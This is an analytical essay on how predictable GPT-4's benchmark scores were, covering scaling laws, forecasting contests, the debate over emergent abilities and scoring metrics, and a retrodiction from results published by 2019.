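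OpenAI published no advance forecast for MMLU, the bar exam or any of the other exams GPT-4 became known for. For its forecast, it chose a test that gives a finely graded score when a model attempts each problem many times, and the scores turned out to follow a simple curve.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict" and gave Hindsight Neglect as its example. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

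The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of losing $50 and a 20% chance of winning $10, so it loses $38 on average. A person takes it and happens to win $10. The correct answer is that taking the bet was a mistake.

The prompt makes this hard. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the outcome agrees with the odds in every solved example, so people who took good bets won and people who took bad ones lost. The examples are labelled correctly, but they fit two rules equally well, one based on the odds and one based on whether the person won. The two rules give different answers to the final question. A model that gets better at picking up patterns from its prompt can do worse here, because the wrong rule is the more obvious pattern.

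Accuracy on this task had fallen with model size until GPT-4, so a forecaster who fitted a curve to the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did. Loss would not have helped the forecaster, since it had improved while accuracy fell. The possibility of a reversal was known in advance from a similar result by Wei and colleagues, which OpenAI cited, but the timing could not be predicted from the small models.

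### Forecasters who used judgment

The blog post's author expected predictions based on intuition to be worse than those based on scaling laws. Forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, allow a comparison. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of each year on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had created.

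| Forecast | Made in | For June of | MATH: forecast | MATH: result | MMLU: forecast | MMLU: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 82% | 86.4% |

*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both first-year results were far out in the tails of the distributions forecast on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. This was partly because the platform limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good forecasting record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

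GPT-4 held the MMLU record in June 2023, so the forecasts for that date are effectively forecasts of GPT-4. Steinhardt's median of 82% was closer to the result than the blog post's 79.4%, even though he made it seven months earlier. The result fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution.

His method did not use compute. He began with Chinchilla's 67.5%. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, was far better at science and mathematics, and combining the two models' strengths would give 74.2%. He estimated from the record scores since 2020 that progress had been 1.2 points a month, and assumed it would slow to three quarters of that rate. This added 10.8 points over a year, for a total of 85%. He also counted specific improvements that researchers had not yet combined, which gave about 79%. He chose a figure between 79% and 85%, then lowered it a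 little because he saw an 18% chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model within the year.

Steinhardt's forecast extrapolated from the trend in scores over time. It didn't require a guess about OpenAI's hardware or a formula for loss, because the trend already reflected the effects of more compute and better methods. But this method needs a recent trend. In early 2021 there was almost none for MMLU, and the forecasters who tried that August predicted too little progress.

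The Hypermind forecasters of 2022 had access to the same trend and still predicted twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4 gave. Their median was even below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought possible with existing methods. Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, so Hypermind's poor result does not show that crowds in general forecast badly. Two benchmarks and one date provide little evidence about who forecasts well. One participant withdrew from the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

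MATH scores were harder to forecast from compute. Minerva raised the record from 6.9% to 50.3%, and an extrapolation from compute would have missed most of that gain. Minerva's largest version scored only about 7 points higher than one with roughly a ninth of the parameters. Having the model solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points.

The next record, 69.6%, came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, roughly attributes 5 points of the gain over Minerva to a larger model, 4 to a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, and 2 to more training data. He guesses that fine-tuning the model on its own correct worked solutions added another 8, and he subtracts 1 because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. GPT-4 set its MMLU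 record with a plain five-example prompt, and he concludes that this improvement came mainly from scaling up.

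## Why can task scores jump while loss falls smoothly?

A model's loss changes whenever the correct text becomes slightly more or less probable, but a test score usually changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right. A model can therefore improve for a long time without its score rising, and then gain many points at once. This makes test scores harder to forecast than loss, because small models' scores may not reflect their improvement.

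Researchers disagree about whether this accounts for all the jumps. If it does, a forecaster can avoid them by extrapolating a smoother measure than the score.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute grows, the score stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. They conclude that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. The table gives some of their examples, with the compute of the first model that showed each one. LaMDA and FLAN are Google language models.

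| Ability | First model to show it | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from fine-tuning on instructions | FLAN, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning on mathematics word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
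| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

All of these appeared below GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but all except the first needed more compute than GPT-2 had.

The figures are less precise than they look, because developers trained only a few sizes of each model. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest Gopher model used 43 times as much as the next largest. Gopher's ability to answer TruthfulQA questions appeared somewhere in that gap, and the data can't show whether its score jumped or rose steadily.

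A task score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. This happened with Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM also read text in only one direction. Its 62-billion-parameter version stayed at chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about nine times the compute, did clearly better.

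To see how common such curves are, Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-bench, a collection of tests from many researchers. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks and jumped with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models on 25. On another 87, scores either jumped only with PaLM or stayed at chance for every model. The remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no pattern. The counts are approximate because two of the researchers sorted the tasks by hand and "near chance" has no exact boundary.

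A task's subject was a poor guide to whether its scores would jump or rise smoothly, so a forecaster could not have guessed this from a test's description. Jumps were most common in tasks tagged as analogical reasoning, word sense, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were relatively rare in arithmetic, although GPT-3's arithmetic was one of the earliest examples of a jump.

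### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

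The clearest case is a task that gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose the answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. Its chance of getting all ten right is that probability raised to the tenth power. A model that is right on 50% of tokens gives a perfect answer 0.1% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time.

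The same arithmetic can turn a smooth scaling law into an apparent jump. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute halves the model's loss on the answer tokens.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per token | Chance of each token | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
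| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 300 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and the next about five. A graph of these scores would stay almost flat and then rise rapidly, although the loss fell at the same rate throughout.

Wei and colleagues had tested this explanation on six BIG-bench tasks, using LaMDA. For models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP, the scores stayed near chance, but the loss on the right answers was already improving as the models grew.

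They did not think this explained everything. On three tasks that ask for written answers, the jump remained when they switched to scores that give partial credit. Many of the other examples, including MMLU and Word in Context, ask the model only to choose between a few options, so long answers cannot be the cause. On three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the point where the score began to rise sharply. They also could not predict from the loss curves at what scale a score would rise.

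Some changes inside the model may also be abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the 2023 paper allowed for some genuine discontinuities. It also reports experiments on small models in which several continuous measures of the output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed sharply at the same time. Those measures are very different from exam scores, so this is weak evidence about how often abrupt changes inside a model cause jumps in test results.

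### Could a forecaster have used the smooth quantity?

All-or-nothing scores still matter when a score with partial credit is available. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The second model in the table gets two thirds of the tokens right but fewer than one answer in fifty, so a user would see little value in it. A forecaster who predicted only the chance of each token would still have to predict when the answers became usable.

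In the ideal case, a forecaster could easily see from the first three models in the table that loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute, extrapolate to a loss of 0.05, and convert that to a score of 61%. The conversion formula, score = exp(−10 × loss), has the same form as the one OpenAI fitted to HumanEval. Extrapolating the three scores directly would be much harder.

Converting loss to a score is harder on real tests, partly because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has one easy question, on which the loss for the whole answer is 0.1, and one hard question, on which it is 8. The average loss is 4.05, which converts to a score of 1.7%. But the model gets the easy question right 90% of the time and the hard one almost never, so its true score is 45%. The forecaster has to convert the loss separately for each question, or at least for groups of similar difficulty, as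 OpenAI did with HumanEval.

A small error in the predicted loss also has a larger effect on the predicted score when the answer is longer. An error of 0.05 per token changes the predicted score for a ten-token answer by a factor of about 1.6, for example from 37% to 61%. For a hundred-token answer, the factor is about 150.

Letting a model attempt each problem many times, as OpenAI did, also avoids the apparent zeros in small models' scores. Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that this works for tests with written answers, but the method takes a lot of compute and requires answers that a program can check.

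### From the probability of an answer to a mark

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer may be a single letter. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest among other words. A larger model has learned that the answer must be one of these letters and gives each of them 0.25. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.4, but accuracy stays at chance.

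Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the losses on right and wrong options fell together as the models grew, partly because larger models assigned extremely low probabilities less often. The two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

Schaeffer returned to the problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which traced how a smooth quantity becomes an unpredictable score. They tested five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and some families consisted of one model saved at several points in its training.

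Accuracy on a question comes from four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back to a probability.
3. Divide that probability by the total for all the options on offer, so that the options add up to 100%.
4. Give one mark if the right answer has the highest probability of the options, and none otherwise.

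For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and each of these quantities across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means every increase in compute comes with a better result, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means every increase comes with a worse result.

| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the right answer's probability | about 90% |
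| Probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Probability after rescaling over the options | about 40% |
| Accuracy | lower still |

The percentages are for ARC's harder questions, and the other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Step 2 makes no difference here because it doesn't change the models' order. Most of the damage comes in step 3, before the result is scored as right or wrong.

This weakens the 2023 argument as practical advice, because a continuous score does not restore the lost predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The results hardly changed, because the Brier score also uses the rescaled probabilities.

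### Why the wrong answers matter

Step 3 uses the probabilities of the wrong options. In the example below, also invented, a small model gets a question right and a larger one gets it wrong.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Right answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 40% | 1 |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 33% | 0 |

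The larger model gives the right answer ten times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer falls from 5.5 to 3.2. It still gets the question wrong, because one wrong answer rose even more in probability. A forecaster who extrapolated the right answer's probability perfectly would have mispredicted the model's score on this question.

The right answer's share of the probability also doesn't always determine whether the model gets the question right. If the share is above 50%, the model must be right. If it is 40% on a four-option question, the model is right when the other three options have 20% each, and wrong when one of them has the remaining 60%.

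One could also try to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rise as compute increases, which suggests that each wrong option might have its own trend. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could fit such trends question by question and extrapolate them.

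### Does averaging help?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the mark depends on whether either option was close in probability to the right one, so gains and losses need not balance. This is a reason to expect some error in a forecast of the average, but they measured only single questions. The mark on a single question can only be 0 or 1, so it is bound to follow compute less closely than an average over thousands of questions.

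Scores on whole benchmarks are much more predictable than results on single questions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared benchmark scores with training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters saved repeatedly during training. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, the correlation was −0.996, meaning that scores rose almost without exception as the loss fell. RACE, a reading test, and WinoGrande had correlations of about −0.98. On the same three benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that results on single questions followed compute only loosely. Averaging over a benchmark therefore removes much of the noise, though not all of it.

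Averaging over many benchmarks may help further. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues (2024) found individual tasks hard to predict but saw clearer trends after combining dozens of them. They fitted a power law between perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and the average error over many language tasks. Finnveden's graph of GPT-3's results shows a similar pattern, in which later models matched the trend on average but scored above or below it on particular tests.

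Averaging many tests smooths out jumps best when the tests improve at different scales. If ten tests each jump from 0% to 100%, but at ten different levels of compute, their average rises in steps of only 10 points. If all ten jump at the same level, the average jumps too. This can happen even within one benchmark. MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects, yet Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

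### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues tested the assumption that Finnveden's method depends on, that models with the same loss are about equally capable. Besides the three larger models, they trained 28 smaller ones from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All the models had nearly the same design and used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, split into tokens the same way. The researchers scored the models on 12 tests, six in each language.

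Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. When plotted against compute instead, the scores fell on different curves for different models on most tests. Loss was therefore the better predictor, and the assumption that models with equal loss get similar scores held up well when the developer changed only model size and the amount of training text.

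On eight of the twelve tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the question-answering test TriviaQA, scores improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM-8K in English and Chinese) stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests are harder because they require specialist knowledge or several steps of arithmetic.

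They describe such a test with a two-part formula:

- If the loss L is above a threshold η, the score is that of random guessing.
- If L is below η, the score is a function f(L) that rises as the loss falls.

This pattern is more a bend than a jump. Scores climb gradually once loss falls below the threshold, so a forecaster with several models past that point can extend the curve. If all the available models are still above the threshold, their scores form a flat line, and the forecaster can't tell from it where the threshold is or how steeply scores will rise afterward.

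Du and colleagues still found a flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve while loss was still above the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. On four-option questions, a model that always answers "A" with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 would show knowledge, and the models reached that only after their loss fell below the threshold.

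They raise the same objection to the 2023 paper, which used the Brier score to show emergent abilities disappearing on four BIG-bench tasks. By their calculation, only the largest model in that paper's graph did better than random guessing. This calculation relies on a guess about how the 2023 paper scaled its scores, so it is weaker evidence than their own measurements.

The value of 2.2 can't be used to forecast GPT-4, because it depends on the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. Such differences may partly explain the mismatch between GPT-3 and Gopher on MMLU. But the finding agrees with the earlier compute figures from Wei and colleagues' compilation. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models were each trained with less than 10²² FLOP, and all of them scored close to chance on MMLU.

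### Predicting the largest model from the rest

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, instead trained a small neural network to find patterns in 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. The inputs were the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They did not include the loss or the training compute.

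On a random tenth of the results, held out from training, the network's typical error was 5 points on a scale of 100. It explained over 95% of the variation in scores, and it did nearly as well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The network was mostly filling gaps between similar results in its training data. If those data include a jump on a task with two solved examples in the prompt, the network can easily predict the jump on the same task with three.

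Forecasting requires a prediction beyond the largest model in the data, so Ye and colleagues also held out the largest models.

| Held-out results | Variation explained | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 95% | 5 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 70% | 13 |
| Largest PaLM | 15% | 27 |

The largest PaLM used about nine times the compute of the next largest, close to the eightfold step from PaLM to GPT-4. An error of 27 points would make most forecasts of GPT-4 useless. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scaling laws, because neural networks often extrapolate badly and this one had no formula to follow. When Ye and colleagues added a tenth of the largest PaLM's results to the training data, the share of variation the network explained rose to 68%. In a separate experiment that held out combinations of model family and task, a common error was predicting jumps that did not happen.

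### Which scores can a forecaster extrapolate?

Together these studies suggest different treatment for different kinds of score.

| Kind of score | Example | Can the forecaster extrapolate it from loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Test on which small models already beat chance | HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Yes, for models trained on similar text |
| Average over dozens of varied tests | Finnveden's average | Yes, usually better than a single test |
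| Answers that must be wholly right | HumanEval | Yes, if small models sometimes succeed and the forecaster allows for differences in difficulty |
| Test on which small models only guess | MMLU, GSM-8K | Only with several models past the point where scores start to rise |
| Single multiple-choice question | One ARC question | Rarely |
| Task on which every existing model guesses | Word in Context before PaLM | No |
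| Task on which larger models do worse | Hindsight Neglect before GPT-4 | No, because the trend can reverse without warning |

Wei and colleagues report that only the largest GPT-3 model scored clearly above chance on MMLU. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had one useful data point and could not measure a slope, so the MMLU scores of that time were a poor guide to GPT-4's.

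## How much could be predicted from what was published by the end of 2019?

A forecaster at the end of 2019 who knew the true compute figures could have come within about five points of GPT-4's score on HellaSwag, a test on which models of GPT-2's size already beat chance. The same forecaster would have failed almost completely to predict GPT-4's ability to do two-digit addition, and would have had no data on the professional exams GPT-4 became known for.

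### What the forecaster had to work with

The best evidence was GPT-2. Radford and colleagues tested it without any further training, on tasks for which other researchers had built specialized systems.

| Test | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (pick the missing noun from ten) | 93.3% | 85.7%, previous best |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.2% | 59.2%, previous best |
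| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 55 | 89, humans |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system that learned without paired translations |
| News summaries (average ROUGE score) | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences from the article |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that search documents |

GPT-2 did best on tasks that resembled its training, such as predicting missing words, and badly on almost everything else, including trivia. Trivia was also hard for Alec Radford, one of its developers, who had thought himself good at it but got 14 of 100 sampled questions right. He and his colleagues called GPT-2's performance without task training "far from use-able" and expected it to do no better than random on many practical tasks.

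The differences between the four model sizes were more encouraging. On Natural Questions, the smallest model did no better than the 1% scored by always giving the most common answer for each type of question, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest. The loss on the training text was close to the loss on new text, and both fell as the models grew. Even the largest model was therefore not yet overfitting, which suggested that a still larger one would do better.

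By the end of 2019, Nvidia had trained a model with 8 billion parameters and Google one with 11 billion. Microsoft followed with 17 billion in early 2020. Brown and colleagues wrote that each increase had brought improvements, and gave this as a reason to try 175 billion. But in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls looking at the same models and thinking that the curves had started to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. He was already sympathetic to scaling, so a neutral reader in 2019 could easily have thought the same.

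MMLU, HumanEval and GSM-8K did not exist yet, and neither did instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. Nobody had systematically measured few-shot ability either. There were hints of it, since Radford and colleagues put example sentence pairs in GPT-2's prompts for translation, and example questions and answers in its prompts for trivia. But they didn't measure how the benefit of examples changes with model size, so nobody could extrapolate it.

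### Extrapolating from models of GPT-2's size

We can imitate a 2019 forecast using results from the GPT-3 paper. Its four smallest models have 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that the largest of these is about the size of GPT-2. We can fit curves to the results of those four models and compare the predictions with the results of the larger ones. The fits below are a new illustration, not forecasts that anyone made at the time.

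The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. The LAMBADA and addition scores are zero-shot. The scores for HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, are few-shot, but the zero-shot scores differ from them by less than a point at every model size.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 33.5 | 0.70 |
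| 350 million | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.65 |
| 760 million | about 60 | 51.3 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 54.9 | 0.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 62.9 | 1.10 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 67.3 | 2.54 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 71.3 | 15.4 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 79.3 | 76.9 |

A forecaster could reasonably have tried three formulas, where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants:

- a straight line, score = a + b × log N
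- a sigmoid like Finnveden's, but fitted to the raw scores
- a power law for the error rate, error = a / N^b, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining errors

These predictions come from fitting each formula to the four smallest models by least squares and extending it to 175 billion parameters, 135 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The second row uses scores that a forecaster in 2019 actually had, the LAMBADA results that Radford and colleagues published for GPT-2's four sizes.

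| Test | Straight line | Sigmoid | Power law | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, from the small GPT-3 models | 108% | 91% | 86% | 76.2% |
| LAMBADA, from GPT-2's four sizes | 96% | 87% | 82% | 76.2% |
| HellaSwag | 101% | 89% | 80% | 79.3% |
| Two-digit addition | 1% | 1% | 1% | 76.9% |

#### LAMBADA

All three formulas overpredict LAMBADA accuracy, even though scores rise at every step. The straight line is the worst, and a careful forecaster would have rejected it because accuracy rose about 20 points per tenfold increase in size between the two smallest versions of GPT-2 but only about 10 between the two largest. The rate then fell further, to about 6 points between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters.

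The prompt probably explains part of the shortfall. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were sensible next words that could not end the sentence, and the prompt did not indicate that the sentence had to end there. A filter that ruled out very common words raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.7% to the 63.2% in the table. Solved examples in the prompt also show that the answer must end the sentence, and with them GPT-3 scored 86.4%, almost exactly what the power law predicts. That agreement may be luck, but a forecaster could have been roughly right about the model's ability and ten points wrong about the published zero-shot score.

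#### HellaSwag, extended to GPT-4

The HellaSwag predictions can be checked against GPT-4, because OpenAI reported its few-shot score on that benchmark. Training the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 9,000 times as much. With compute instead of model size as the input, the power law predicts 90% for GPT-4 and the sigmoid predicts 98%. GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

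The curves predict the timing much less accurately than the score. The power law doesn't reach 95.3% until about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 70 times GPT-4's compute. At the growth rate of the largest training runs, that is two and a half to three years late. The sigmoid reaches 95.3% at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14 to 16 months early. A forecaster couldn't tell from the four data points which curve to prefer.

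Even this result makes the method look slightly better than it is. I chose HellaSwag knowing that its scores rise smoothly. The fit also treats all compute as equivalent, although GPT-4's developers had three more years of better methods. Finnveden's sigmoid started at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A sigmoid like that predicts 97% for the largest GPT-3 model, which is 18 points too high, instead of 89%.

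#### Two-digit addition

On addition without examples in the prompt, the four small models got fewer than 1% of answers right. Every formula therefore gives a forecast of about 1% for GPT-3, which scored 76.9%. With few-shot prompts, the small models scored 2.0%, 4.1%, 3.5% and 4.5%. Extending those scores with a straight line gives 9%, and with a sigmoid 18%, but GPT-3 scored 100%.

Scores from slightly larger models would have improved the forecast. A sigmoid through the zero-shot addition scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters predicts 36% for the largest model. That is less than half the real score, but the forecaster would have known from it that larger models would learn to add. The 6.7-billion-parameter model used only three to six times as much compute as GPT-2.

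*The Scaling Hypothesis* offers an explanation for the flat start. A network can store tens of thousands of memorized sums in the space a general method for addition would need, so memorizing is at first the more efficient way to reduce the loss. A large enough collection of text contains too many sums to memorize, and past some point the general method becomes more efficient. This is a conjecture, and Branwen gives no way to calculate where the change happens. If it is right, small models' scores can't reveal the general method because those models haven't learned it yet.

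### Which systems would get the compute?

All of these fits assume that the forecaster knows what kind of system the compute will train. The largest training runs in 2019, such as AlphaStar's, produced systems that played games. A forecaster told only that the largest run of 2022 would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well have predicted a program that beat everyone at several complicated video games, and would have had no reason to predict one that could pass the bar exam.

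A forecaster who knew that the compute would go to language models would still have had several kinds to consider. In 2019 the leading model that relied on fine-tuning was Google's BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a missing word. Google's 11-billion-parameter model also relied on fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues planned to try fine-tuning GPT-2 too, but wrote that it was unclear whether more data and a larger model could make up for the inefficiency of reading in only one direction. Someone who expected a very large BERT would have predicted excellent scores on the standard language benchmarks of the time, but only after fine-tuning.

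In 2022, it was still unclear what kind of model companies would scale up. That year, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen expected a scaled-up successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could play games, control a robot arm and hold a conversation. He later added a note that Google ended the Gato research after ChatGPT's success, when it merged its AI laboratories and told them to build a competitor. Branwen was right that companies would use far more compute, but ChatGPT changed what Google used it for.

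The thought experiment avoids most of this difficulty by giving the forecaster the training compute of *language models* only. This excludes the game-playing and robotics systems, and also BERT if "language models" means models in the GPT series.

### Does the compute figure give away the answer?

A sceptic can object that the compute figure is evidence about abilities. Companies pay for a large training run because smaller ones worked. Someone who learns in 2019 that OpenAI will use 10,000 times GPT-2's compute to train a single language model also learns that the results of smaller models along the way will not disappoint OpenAI enough to make it stop.

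The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that scaling language models will keep producing useful gains. If it does, they think there is a 50% chance that somebody will train a model of GPT-4's size by 2022, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance. Learning that the run happened raises the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81%

The forecaster has gone from doubting the scaling trend to being fairly confident in it, without seeing a single test score.

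I think the objection is correct, but it affects the forecaster's confidence much more than the predicted scores. None of the curves above uses the fact that OpenAI was pleased with its results. A forecaster who did use it would have more reason to trust a prediction of 90% on HellaSwag, but would still predict 1% on addition, since the size of a budget doesn't show which abilities justified it. Large budgets also sometimes achieve very little, as with Megatron-Turing NLG.

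How much the compute figure reveals also depends on when OpenAI committed to the training run. It committed to GPT-3 based on GPT-2 and its own unpublished experiments. Branwen recalled, without being certain, that OpenAI settled GPT-3's design around June 2019 and stopped training it around December. If so, GPT-3's compute shows that the people closest to the evidence were optimistic, but not that they were right. GPT-4's compute reveals more, because OpenAI had seen GPT-3 succeed before it paid for that run. Knowing GPT-4's compute therefore gives a forecaster limited to work published by the end of 2019 a hint about results that the public saw in May 2020. The hint is worth much less to a forecaster who already has the GPT-3 paper.

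The objection would matter less for someone making a real forecast today, who can predict roughly what a language model would score if a company trained it with a given amount of compute. Such a forecast doesn't require knowing whether anyone will pay for the run. A forecast that includes a date does require knowing this, so for those forecasts the retrodiction makes the method look better than it would be in practice.

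### What the results of 2020 added

With the GPT-3 paper, the forecaster can fit the curves to all eight models, so the extrapolation to GPT-4 covers a factor of about 70 in compute instead of 9,000. On HellaSwag, the power law still predicts 90% for GPT-4, while the sigmoid's prediction falls from 98% to 94%, halving the gap between them. The forecaster also knows that the power law, fitted to the four smallest models, had predicted GPT-3's score to within about a point.

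The new results were more useful for forecasting the tasks on which small models had failed. Two-digit addition had gone from hopeless to nearly solved, so a forecaster could expect scores on other such tasks to start rising too. But the paper gave no way to tell which ones, or when. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asked "How do we predict what emerges when?" and did not answer. A later blog post, *gpt-4 prediction*, observes that the order in which abilities appear has little to do with how difficult they seem to people, since GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. The scores are consistent with this. On one test of translation into English, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a few-shot BLEU score of 29.2, compared with 39.5 for the largest model, but it got fewer than one in twenty two-digit additions right.

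Branwen was much more confident about the general direction. He had expected the curves to bend, saw that they hadn't, and concluded that developers could usefully go to trillions of parameters for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Judging by eye from the graphs, he thought models would solve many benchmarks, such as WinoGrande, by 10 trillion parameters. That prediction can't be tested directly, because developers soon turned to smaller models trained on more text. He also argued that nothing in GPT-3's results on benchmarks like LAMBADA or WinoGrande would suggest that it could write poems, jokes or mostly working programming tutorials. Even an accurate forecast of every score in the paper would not have predicted these abilities.

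Few researchers agreed with Branwen at first. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says most were disappointed that a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 had gained so little on benchmarks. Half a year later, by Branwen's account, the paper describing the model had won an award and researchers were claiming they had predicted its results all along, though its data had not changed. Branwen had been arguing for scaling, so he was not a neutral observer, but his account is a useful warning about hindsight.

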